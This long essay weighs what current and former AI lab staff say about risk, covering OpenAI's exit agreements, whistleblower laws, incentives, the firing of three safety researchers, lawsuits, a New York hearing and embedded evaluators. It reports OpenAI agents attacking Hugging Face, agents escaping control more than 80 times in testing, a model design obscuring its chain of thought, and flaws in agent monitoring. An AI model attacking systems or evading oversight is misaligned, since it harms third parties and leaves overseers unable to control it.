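The former employees whose accusations or forecasts reached the news chose to speak, but thousands of others who left the same companies, or still work there, have said nothing in public. Some of them presumably think their employers behave well, while others may be worried but unwilling to risk their savings or their next job. Knowing how many people are in each group would help, but for several years OpenAI's contracts made that very hard to find out.

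### OpenAI's exit contracts

Technology companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages. Business Insider explains that equity often makes up most of an employee's pay, because people accept a lower starting salary in the hope that the stake will one day be worth millions. Employees normally keep whatever has vested when they leave.

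OpenAI had a different arrangement, which the news site Vox revealed on 17 May 2024. Departing staff received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for life, according to a passage from Vox's report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). Even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that this threat was "egregious and unusual".

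Because the agreement barred signers from mentioning it, outsiders couldn't tell who was under it. When someone asked William Saunders that spring why he had left OpenAI, he answered "no comment". He might have been content, tired of the question or afraid of losing his equity. Cullen O'Keefe, who had left for a legal research institute, could say that he was under no such obligation, so people who didn't say the same began to look as though they had signed. Their silence was only weak evidence, since many people dislike talking to reporters. Saunders testified to the Senate in September, after OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from the ban, though he may have had other reasons for waiting.

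Altman replied to Vox's report a day later, in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He wrote that the company had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity". He called the clause one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him as head of OpenAI, and added that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". The claim about clawbacks may well be true, but it isn't much of a defence, because the threat of losing equity could keep former staff quiet without OpenAI ever carrying it out.

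Company documents that Vox published within days cast doubt on the second part. They included incorporation papers dated 10 April 2023 that Altman had signed. Under a separation letter, departing employees were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units, according to an extract that a blogger, Hasnain, posted. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed that letter. He told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

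Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clause. His signature proves only that he had the chance to read them, and chief executives often sign things they haven't read. But if Kwon's account is right, people at OpenAI noticed the clause about a month before Vox wrote about it. If Altman didn't know, then none of them mentioned it to him during that month. OpenAI almost certainly knew, and Altman probably did too.

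Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, accused Altman of lying to staff about what Altman had known. Markov was one of twelve people who asked a judge in April 2025 for permission to comment on Musk's lawsuit (Fortune, 2025). By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so the signed papers are better evidence than his accusation.

OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. It also said it was changing its exit paperwork and would not enforce the ban on criticism unless the company had also promised not to criticize the employee. Outsiders couldn't easily check whether everyone had received the message, because anyone who hadn't would still have believed they had to keep quiet. Former employees were still not free to reveal trade secrets.

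Less is public about the contracts at other labs, but what people do after leaving gives some indication of the terms. Coxon attacked Anthropic by name on the day he resigned, and Zarkesh published his letter three months after he left. Either their contracts allowed this or Anthropic decided that enforcing them would look worse than the criticism. Neither man described a safety test or a model in any detail, and an ordinary confidentiality agreement would cover such details. That may be one reason why resignation posts contain far more judgements than observations.

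### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The signatories wanted companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

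They also pointed out that whistleblower statutes mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, while the dangers the signatories had in mind were not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face and had warned the government. It is unclear whether any federal law would have protected that person. The federal act that covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees.

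Several laws and proposals now deal with parts of the problem.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents | Protection for reporting catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act | In force |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, including contractors | Protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act | In force |
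| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | Current and former employees and contractors | Protection for reporting security flaws, violations of law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger | Pending in Congress |
| New York City proposal | People who report AI companies that break the law | A share of the fine | Under consideration at an October hearing |

Sayidali and colleagues say that SB 53 protects a warning about danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who thinks a model might help a few criminals would have to estimate how much harm they could do before knowing whether the law protected her. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify at all, because managing safety risks wasn't his job.

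Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill has no such threshold. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it would let people take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and someone who lost a job for doing so could get it back, with double back pay. They would have six years to bring a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The American rules are for people who go to an official or a manager, so they would not obviously cover a thread on X. The EU directive does protect some public disclosures, for example when the danger is imminent.

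Grassley blames secrecy agreements for the problem. When he introduced the bill, his office's release, carried by Capitol Releases as *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, treated AI companies' use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as fact. The Senate Judiciary Committee's later *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes their use as "alleged". OpenAI's old contract is well documented, but nobody has shown that the whole industry uses similar ones.

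The bill has support from members of both parties and 22 campaign groups, but it has sat in a Senate committee since May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democrat, Chris Coons, offered almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending as of early November. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then take control of both chambers. Grassley, a Republican, will therefore no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

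Another proposal in Congress could weaken existing whistleblower protection. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House package that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones. Its sponsor hoped for a floor vote in December. The draft it was based on had its own whistleblower provisions, so lab staff in California might exchange one set of protections for another, or have neither for a time.

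New York City's plan is the only one of the four that would pay whistleblowers. KSAT reported it as one of several ideas before the City Council when Coxon and other former lab staff testified on 5 October. Dyck and his colleagues' study of corporate fraud suggests that rewards lead more insiders to come forward without increasing the number of baseless claims. But a whistleblower can share in a fine only if somebody broke a law, so the plan wouldn't help a researcher who is alarmed by something her company is doing legally.

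Even with a good statute, retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that coworkers who watched it happen will have drawn their own conclusions about speaking up.

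### Ten warnings from 4,000 people

All this affects how to read the number of people who do come forward. Suppose a lab employs $N$ people, a share $a$ of them are alarmed, and a share $s$ of the alarmed ones say so in public. Then

$$\text{public warnings} = N \times a \times s$$

In a hypothetical lab with 4,000 staff, if half are alarmed and 0.5% of those speak, the public hears 4,000 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 10 warnings. If only 5% are alarmed but 5% of those speak, the public also hears 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 10 warnings. Ten warnings are about equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and a reader can't tell from the count whether half the staff are alarmed or only one in twenty.

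Changes in the number of warnings are just as hard to interpret. Suppose 5% of the staff are alarmed, but a contract keeps the share who speak down to 0.5%, and the public hears one warning. If the company drops the contract and the share who speak rises to 5%, the public hears ten warnings, although nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI dropped its contract in 2024, so the larger number of warnings since then is poor evidence that its staff have become more worried.

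The people who speak are also likely to be more worried than the people who don't. If the 200 alarmed employees in the second lab put the risk of disaster at 30% and the other 3,800 put it at 2%, the average across the staff is 3.4%. Readers who know the staff's views only from the ten resignation posts would think the average was 30%.

Something like this may be going on with Coxon. He told the New York City Council that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and agreed with him, said only that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. The two figures describe different events, so they aren't strictly comparable, but Coxon sounds much more pessimistic now that he has left than Hubinger does.

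One way around the problem is to look at what people say when they have little to lose by saying it. An anonymous survey of everyone at one lab would be ideal, but none seems to be public. The next best evidence is what current staff have said under their own names.

### The people who stayed

In July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,386 signatories by early September, according to Financial Express (2026). The statement says that a good outcome from AI is "not guaranteed" and that the world may need the option to buy time. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

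Signing the statement carried about as little risk as dissent ever does. Dario Amodei signed it, as did four of Anthropic's other co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. An Anthropic employee who agreed with the statement had no reason to fear the boss's reaction, and one who disagreed might even have felt some pressure to sign. The number of signatures is therefore a better guide than the number of resignations to how many people share the concern, though it may slightly overstate the number.

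But the statement is mild. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand could sincerely sign it, since an option to slow down is worth having even if nobody uses it. It doesn't show that 1,386 people expect disaster or want to slow down now. It certainly doesn't show that they agree with Coxon that neither company is acting responsibly, since five of them founded one of the two. Thousands of their colleagues didn't sign, and there is no way to tell which of them disagreed, never opened the email, or thought the statement too weak to bother with.

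Nolan names two people at Anthropic who went much further, Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a thread replying to Coxon's that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger wrote that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, and isn't clearly on track to get one.

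These statements are stronger evidence than another resignation letter would have been, because both men kept working for the company they were describing and neither had a departure to justify. Marks's remark about seniority, if true, also refutes the idea that fear is something junior staff pick up from the internet. But he gave no numbers, and he knows some teams better than others. Both men also lead AI safety research, and a company hires people for that work partly because they already worry about safety.

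Hubinger also agreed with less of what Coxon wrote than it first appears. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away, while Hubinger spoke of "the next decade", or ten years. He added that he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Coxon has said much the same about present models.

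There is less of this from OpenAI, although one example comes from its chief scientist, Pachocki. Days before Coxon's thread, he wrote in a post called "An Alien Mind" that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Coxon's claim that many at OpenAI haven't taken the stakes to heart isn't true of Pachocki, though it could still be true of the rest of the staff.

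A 2022 AI Impacts survey gives some idea of how unusual these opinions are. It asked people who publish on machine learning how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Nolan notes that this is close to Hubinger's figure. But Hubinger's figure covers only ten years and the survey question had no time limit, so he is more worried than the typical respondent was. The survey shows that concern about these risks is common among people who never worked at a frontier lab, but it didn't measure what proportion of lab staff are concerned.

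Some current staff defend their employers in public. At the New York hearing, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the Council that they were focused on safety and that AI was already improving people's lives. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to estimate the probability of the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer flippant. It also wasn't reassuring, since Dwyer didn't say the real figure was lower. Companies choose whom to send to hearings, so the testimony shows what the companies want to say but very little about what their staff think.

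Former staff who defend an old employer are harder to find, partly because people who leave happy don't make news. The nearest substitute is what the critics concede. Rosie Campbell said under oath that OpenAI was probably safer than xAI. Coxon complained to Axios of what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia at Anthropic about OpenAI and China. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he told a Stanford audience in November that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research. He said he might go back. Ten days later he told AFP that there wasn't enough time for safety research and that only politics could slow the companies down. He seems not to have made up his mind, and it would be unfair to hold either remark against him.

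### Shares, funds and new jobs

Kokotajlo took the largest known financial risk. When he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, about 85% of what his family owned. OpenAI later changed its policy, so he should have been able to keep the equity, but he had refused before he knew that. His willingness to lose that much is therefore good evidence of what he believed about OpenAI, though only weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

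Coxon's position is more mixed. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Ten weeks later, the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the stake he gave up would probably have been worth a lot.

Coxon had kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford, the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether this hurt his credibility. Coxon agreed that it was "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro". He said he would give it away if he thought doing so would change anything. After some days of ridicule, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported.

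Until he made that promise, his shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, because they would presumably lose value if governments listened to him and held OpenAI back. He has not disclosed how many he owns or named the organisations, so nobody can yet check whether he has kept his word. He also hopes to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in safety research, and the groups that receive his money may include potential employers. That is a small conflict of interest, which naming the recipients would largely resolve.

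People who leave a company often keep a financial stake in it. Fortune's *‘I’m just stuck’* (2026) describes a former OpenAI researcher with $700,000 of equity that he considers overvalued and can't sell. An owner is more believable when he says his shares are overpriced than when he says they are underpriced. Most people in his position would have a reason to stay quiet until they could sell.

Aschenbrenner has the opposite incentive. If his investment fund owns companies that would profit from rapid progress, he gains when investors adopt his view that AGI may be close. Unlike most forecasters, he also loses money if he is wrong. Readers should therefore treat his confidence as sincere but remember that persuading people has become part of his business.

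New jobs create interests too. Jan Leike, who complained that OpenAI gave his team too little computing power, went to Anthropic, as Markov did. Murati and Sutskever each founded an AI company, so both testified about a competitor. People who move into advocacy or forecasting, as Kokotajlo did, depend on donors and an audience who think the danger is real and close, which would make it hard for them to say it had been a false alarm.

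The companies' interests are of the same kind but far larger. *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026) puts Clark's fortune after the share sale at $23.3 billion, more than ten thousand times what Kokotajlo had at risk. Clark has pledged to give 80% of his equity to charity, but he can revoke the pledge. All seven co-founders have made the same pledge, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (KSL) values at $112 billion at the offering price. That implies their equity is worth $140 billion in total, so they would keep $28 billion between them even if all seven gave the full 80%.

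So generosity on this scale doesn't remove the founders' financial interest. It may even give them a respectable reason to care about the share price, because each fall now leaves less money for the poor or other recipients. Someone who thinks she will spend a fortune well can more easily defend whatever keeps it growing. Zarkesh described the same habit of mind when he wrote about why good people at Anthropic want to stay ahead.

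Ordinary employees also have a financial reason to stay quiet. An Anthropic employee who holds equity has written that it doesn't affect their decisions very much. They may be right, but people are bad at judging this about themselves. KSL reports that many of Anthropic's staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so for now anything that hurts the company also hurts them. As a rough test, if money keeps worried staff quiet, public criticism of Anthropic should increase once they have sold. An increase wouldn't prove much about their earlier silence, because they would also find it easier to quit by then. But if criticism didn't increase, that would suggest most of the quiet staff had not been holding back much.

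### Does doom sell AI?

Some sceptics think warnings of extinction are a kind of advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Coxon anticipated this when he wrote that his thread was not a marketing stunt, citing as his main evidence that he held no Anthropic shares. That was a good answer about Anthropic but an incomplete one about OpenAI, whose shares he still held and whose technology he had called just as dangerous.

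His later appeals are more convincing evidence of his motives. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he stood outside its headquarters with protesters and said the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement. He wants political action to slow all the labs down. Someone promoting a share price would be unlikely to campaign for the government to interfere with the business. The objection therefore doesn't explain why he spoke, and it is even weaker for Kokotajlo, whom OpenAI would have paid under its contract to keep quiet.

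But a warning can help sales even if nobody intends it to. In September, millions of people who had never thought about Anthropic read that its technology might be powerful enough to kill them, and in November investors bought a record amount of its stock. The shares finished their first day about 13% below the offering valuation. This doesn't show whether Coxon's thread affected the price, but the thread plainly didn't scare buyers off.

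The advertising theory is more plausible for executives. They own the shares and are still building the technology, and talking about danger lets them sound both powerful and responsible. But the theory's plausibility also depends on what they say. A company gets good publicity from saying that its technology could change everything and that it is the careful one, but not from Hubinger's admission, made while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, that the company has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A cynic could answer that frankness is part of Anthropic's brand, but if reassuring and alarming statements both count as marketing, no statement could count against the theory.

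The theory is about why people say something, not whether it is true. A manufacturer that boasts about a fast car may have built one, and anyone with a stopwatch can check. People can also test claims about what AI can do. Because claims about extinction can't be tested this way, the speaker's motives matter more there, and a reader should give less weight to an executive with billions in shares than to a researcher with none.

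### One circle, one purse

The other common objection is that the people sounding the alarm all know each other, share a philosophy and depend on the same donors. This is partly true. Many of them have connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Kokotajlo worked at a small research group concerned with long-term risks before he joined OpenAI. Anthropic's founders come from similar circles. Jared Kaplan, one of them, recalls that he and Amodei got to know each other as students by discussing which charitable causes did the most good.

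Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. So a researcher who quits a lab over safety may well apply to an organisation funded by the same donor as the outside group that investigates the lab.

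Stan's report also complicates the objection, because much of the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. Under Coxon's own pledge, for example, safety groups will receive more if OpenAI does well. If donors' interests shape what these groups say, they should be inclined to go easy on the companies. A group that persuaded governments to stop the labs would shrink its own future budget. That makes it hard to argue that funders are simply paying for predictions of doom, but it also means that critics, evaluators and companies could all come to depend on the same share prices, which is a different reason for concern.

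Forecasts from people who share a philosophy aren't fully independent evidence, though the people may still be right, and may share the philosophy because they looked at the same evidence. If one insider's forecast has the invented likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier, ten insiders who reached it independently would have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 58. Ten who all took it from one essay would still have a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio for this group is somewhere in between, and for forecasts of AGI it is probably closer to 1.5.

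The objection has much less force against observations. Microsoft, which isn't part of any group of altruists worried about AI, eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. Kwon had no ideological reason to write that he was confused about where Altman got his impression. Some of the speakers also don't fit the description. Coxon came from pretraining, not from a safety team, and the researchers who gave AI Impacts the 5% estimate in 2022 were a much wider group than one movement.

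Agreement among people who run AI companies deserves the same discount, since they also tend to move in one circle and raise money from some of the same investors.

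## How can a dispute between a lab and its former staff be settled?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Both sides have published their versions, but most of the evidence that could settle the dispute is on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders can try to obtain such evidence through a lawsuit, a public hearing, or an evaluator the company allows on site. People tried all three in 2026, with very uneven results.

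### Why did OpenAI fire them?

The dispute began with a 1 September story in the technology site The Information, which claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Many current models work through problems in an internal written record called a chain of thought, which safety researchers read for signs of trouble. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, arguing that companies should keep their models' chains of thought readable. OpenAI suspected a leak and began looking for the source.

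The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published in late October, has the fullest account of what happened next. OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Some of them had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The company had some reason to worry about its secrets, since the authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

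The researchers answered with an open letter, quoted at length in Financial Express, to OpenAI's directors and several of its oversight bodies. They denied mishandling sensitive information, said the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", and asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders replied that the three had "violated clear policies" and that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The leaders said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

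The two sides agree on quite a lot. Both say that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, partly on Signal. They also agree that OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and that METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help investigate that summer's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also agrees with the letter that keeping models open to monitoring will take a commitment from the whole industry.

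OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the rules were clear, whether anyone passed on a secret, and why OpenAI acted. All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any such leak to The Information. The three cases differ, so a finding about one person wouldn't settle the other two.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he had talked to a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He replied that talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department nearly a year ago to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and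 reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

OpenAI could quickly settle some of this by releasing its records. Wang's request to the IT department and whatever message gave Balesni his permission should both be dated. The written rules on talking to METR, as they stood in August, would show how clear they were. OpenAI also has its investigators' findings. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable, but the three could give it permission to publish them.

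The messages were deleted from both ends of the conversation, so nobody can use them to show whether anyone leaked. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. If he's right, their use is weak evidence of a leak, because most people who use them aren't leaking. OpenAI's remark about a further breach of trust is also weak evidence, because a company would say that whether the file it was keeping private was damning to the staff or embarrassing to itself. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI later described a "pattern of misconduct", again without details.

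Motive is the hardest part to settle. Balesni first wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He later said that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep after a rollercoaster summer". That explanation fits the public facts about as well as retaliation does, and he deserves some credit for mentioning it.

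### What Musk v. Altman decided

A lawsuit is the strongest tool for getting evidence from a company, because each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath, and a judge can punish anyone who refuses. Lawsuits are also slow. Musk filed his case against OpenAI in 2024, and the trial took place in April and May 2026.

The two sides chose the witnesses, which shaped the testimony. Musk, who was running a competitor, accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose as a nonprofit. His lawyers picked Campbell because her experience fit that accusation, and they paid Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour to testify as an expert, according to the Associated Press. The testimony could still be true, but a lawyer has no reason to call a former employee whose memories help the other side, so the witnesses, like people who post resignation letters, were not a fair sample of former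 staff.

Questioning from opposing lawyers partly makes up for this. Campbell, Musk's own witness, conceded that OpenAI was probably safer than xAI, which did not help Musk's case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes how Musk's lawyers confronted Altman on the stand with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner. He answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," which nobody can check against a document. The lawyers' questions about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake, such as the fusion firm Helion, were more useful because the answers can be checked against ownership records and contracts.

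The case also damaged Musk. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake in OpenAI and wanted control to pass to his children. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Musk was warning about AI while building a company "in the exact same space".

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had filed his suit too late, Tabios reported, and the judge then dismissed the case. The jury did not decide which man was telling the truth, although the Associated Press had written before the verdict that it would get to. The verdict doesn't show whether Murati, Campbell or McCauley described OpenAI accurately, so OpenAI can't fairly cite it as proof that its safety practices were sound, and critics can't treat the testimony as though a court had accepted it. Readers can still weigh the sworn accounts and private messages from the trial for themselves.

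A lawsuit by the three researchers would address their dispute much more directly than Musk's suit addressed the safety claims, because the central question would be why OpenAI fired them. Their lawyers could ask for the IT request and the investigators' findings. They could also ask how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal to talk to outsiders. If several had done so and kept their jobs, the official explanation would be less believable. But most lawsuits settle before trial, and many employment contracts require private arbitration, from which the public may learn nothing.

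### What a state can demand

A government can demand documents before it sues anyone. In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first suit by a state over such attacks.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta objects that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. So a subpoena doesn't guarantee much disclosure, at least at first. But he also writes that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that's accurate, the investigation produced a figure that no former employee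 had made public. Reuters notes that AI companies have disclosed some incidents only after independent researchers found them.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent one. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* includes his reply and notes that no court has tested any of the allegations.

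Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Former staff have said this about OpenAI since 2024, and the state will now have to try to prove it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company itself had called the July attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards, so the state already has some evidence. The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, but this is a forecast, and California could win all the money it seeks without proving it.

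### The New York hearing

Four days after the dismissals, the New York City Council heard from dozens of speakers on AI. The main topic was AI's dangers, which Gonzalez Rogers had mostly kept out of her courtroom. A public hearing is quick and open, and the questioners can raise any subject.

The New York City Council can issue subpoenas, but they don't guarantee attendance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta sent representatives to its AI oversight hearing. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, answered a subpoena with a letter saying it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. The city is pursuing legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*.

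Coxon told the Council that the labs had a startup mindset of moving fast and fixing things later, which "works for a photo sharing app". Dugan, who covered the session for The Wall Street Journal, reports that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, joined remotely to warn about where an AI arms race could lead. Turner said, "We are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home." These statements are judgements, forecasts and an accusation of racing. Coxon's remark comes closest to an observation, but to make it one he would have had to describe a particular thing that somebody broke and hadn't fixed. There isn't much time to press anyone for such details in a hearing with 14 panels.

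The companies' answers were no more specific. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the people they sent. Anthropic's Logan Graham runs the team that probes its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer heads policy development and operations, and the witnesses from Google and Meta also worked on policy. When a question about the fired researchers came up, Dwyer said that she wasn't involved in the decision and didn't know whether they were fired for sharing information. She added that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. OpenAI may well have such policies, but that doesn't show whether it followed them here. To get facts about a dismissal, a council needs to ask for someone who took part in it.

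The question may also have been about the wrong kind of leak. Dugan describes the alleged leak as information about rogue agents, while the Journal later reported that OpenAI was looking for a leak of model designs. These would be quite different offences, because the public has a strong interest in hearing about agents that escape and a much weaker one in model designs.

After Dwyer declined to put a number on the worst case, Menin asked about Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks are unacceptable but as many people as possible should have the technology. She didn't say which bad things the public should accept.

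KSAT reported that she told the Council OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep the model under control. That answer could be useful, because outsiders can hold the company to this standard and ask for a document making that case. Neither KSAT nor Dugan mentions an oath, so her answers should carry less weight than Campbell's or Murati's sworn testimony. Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward confidentially. If anyone does, their accounts may be better evidence than the testimony given at the hearing.

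### Evaluators inside the building

An evaluator working inside a lab can look at logs, code and unreleased models that a court might take years to obtain. But the evaluator can't force the company to give access, and the terms of their agreement determine how much the public learns about the findings.

OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have varied a good deal. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a summer exercise by METR and Redwood. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three others, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of these evaluators published their conditions, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

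| Evaluator | Access | What OpenAI controls | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each, with internal code, documents and some staff | It escorted both of them and could redact their findings | A broad summary that couldn't disclose the redactions |
| Apollo Research, from November | Six people for four months, with selected models and training data | It chooses which staff they can talk to and can withhold material | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affected them |
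| Transluce, from December | Six weeks with a handful of models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | It approves the team and any request for more access | A report on released models only |

METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received 61 pages and says it has fixed the problems that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The rules on redaction have since improved. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when a deletion weakened their conclusions, so readers can allow for the gap. Transluce will also give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

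METR has its own agreement with OpenAI to study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and the work may be valuable, but it isn't much of a check on anybody's testimony.

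Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's deal with METR provides more access, including office space and internal tools, but Anthropic's staff still can't share some categories of information, including model architectures. Keeping architectures secret makes commercial sense, but it could prevent evaluators from learning that a design hides a model's reasoning, which is what Balesni and Korbak were worried about.

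Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and desks. But Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because it hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027 and OpenAI will decide whether that happens.

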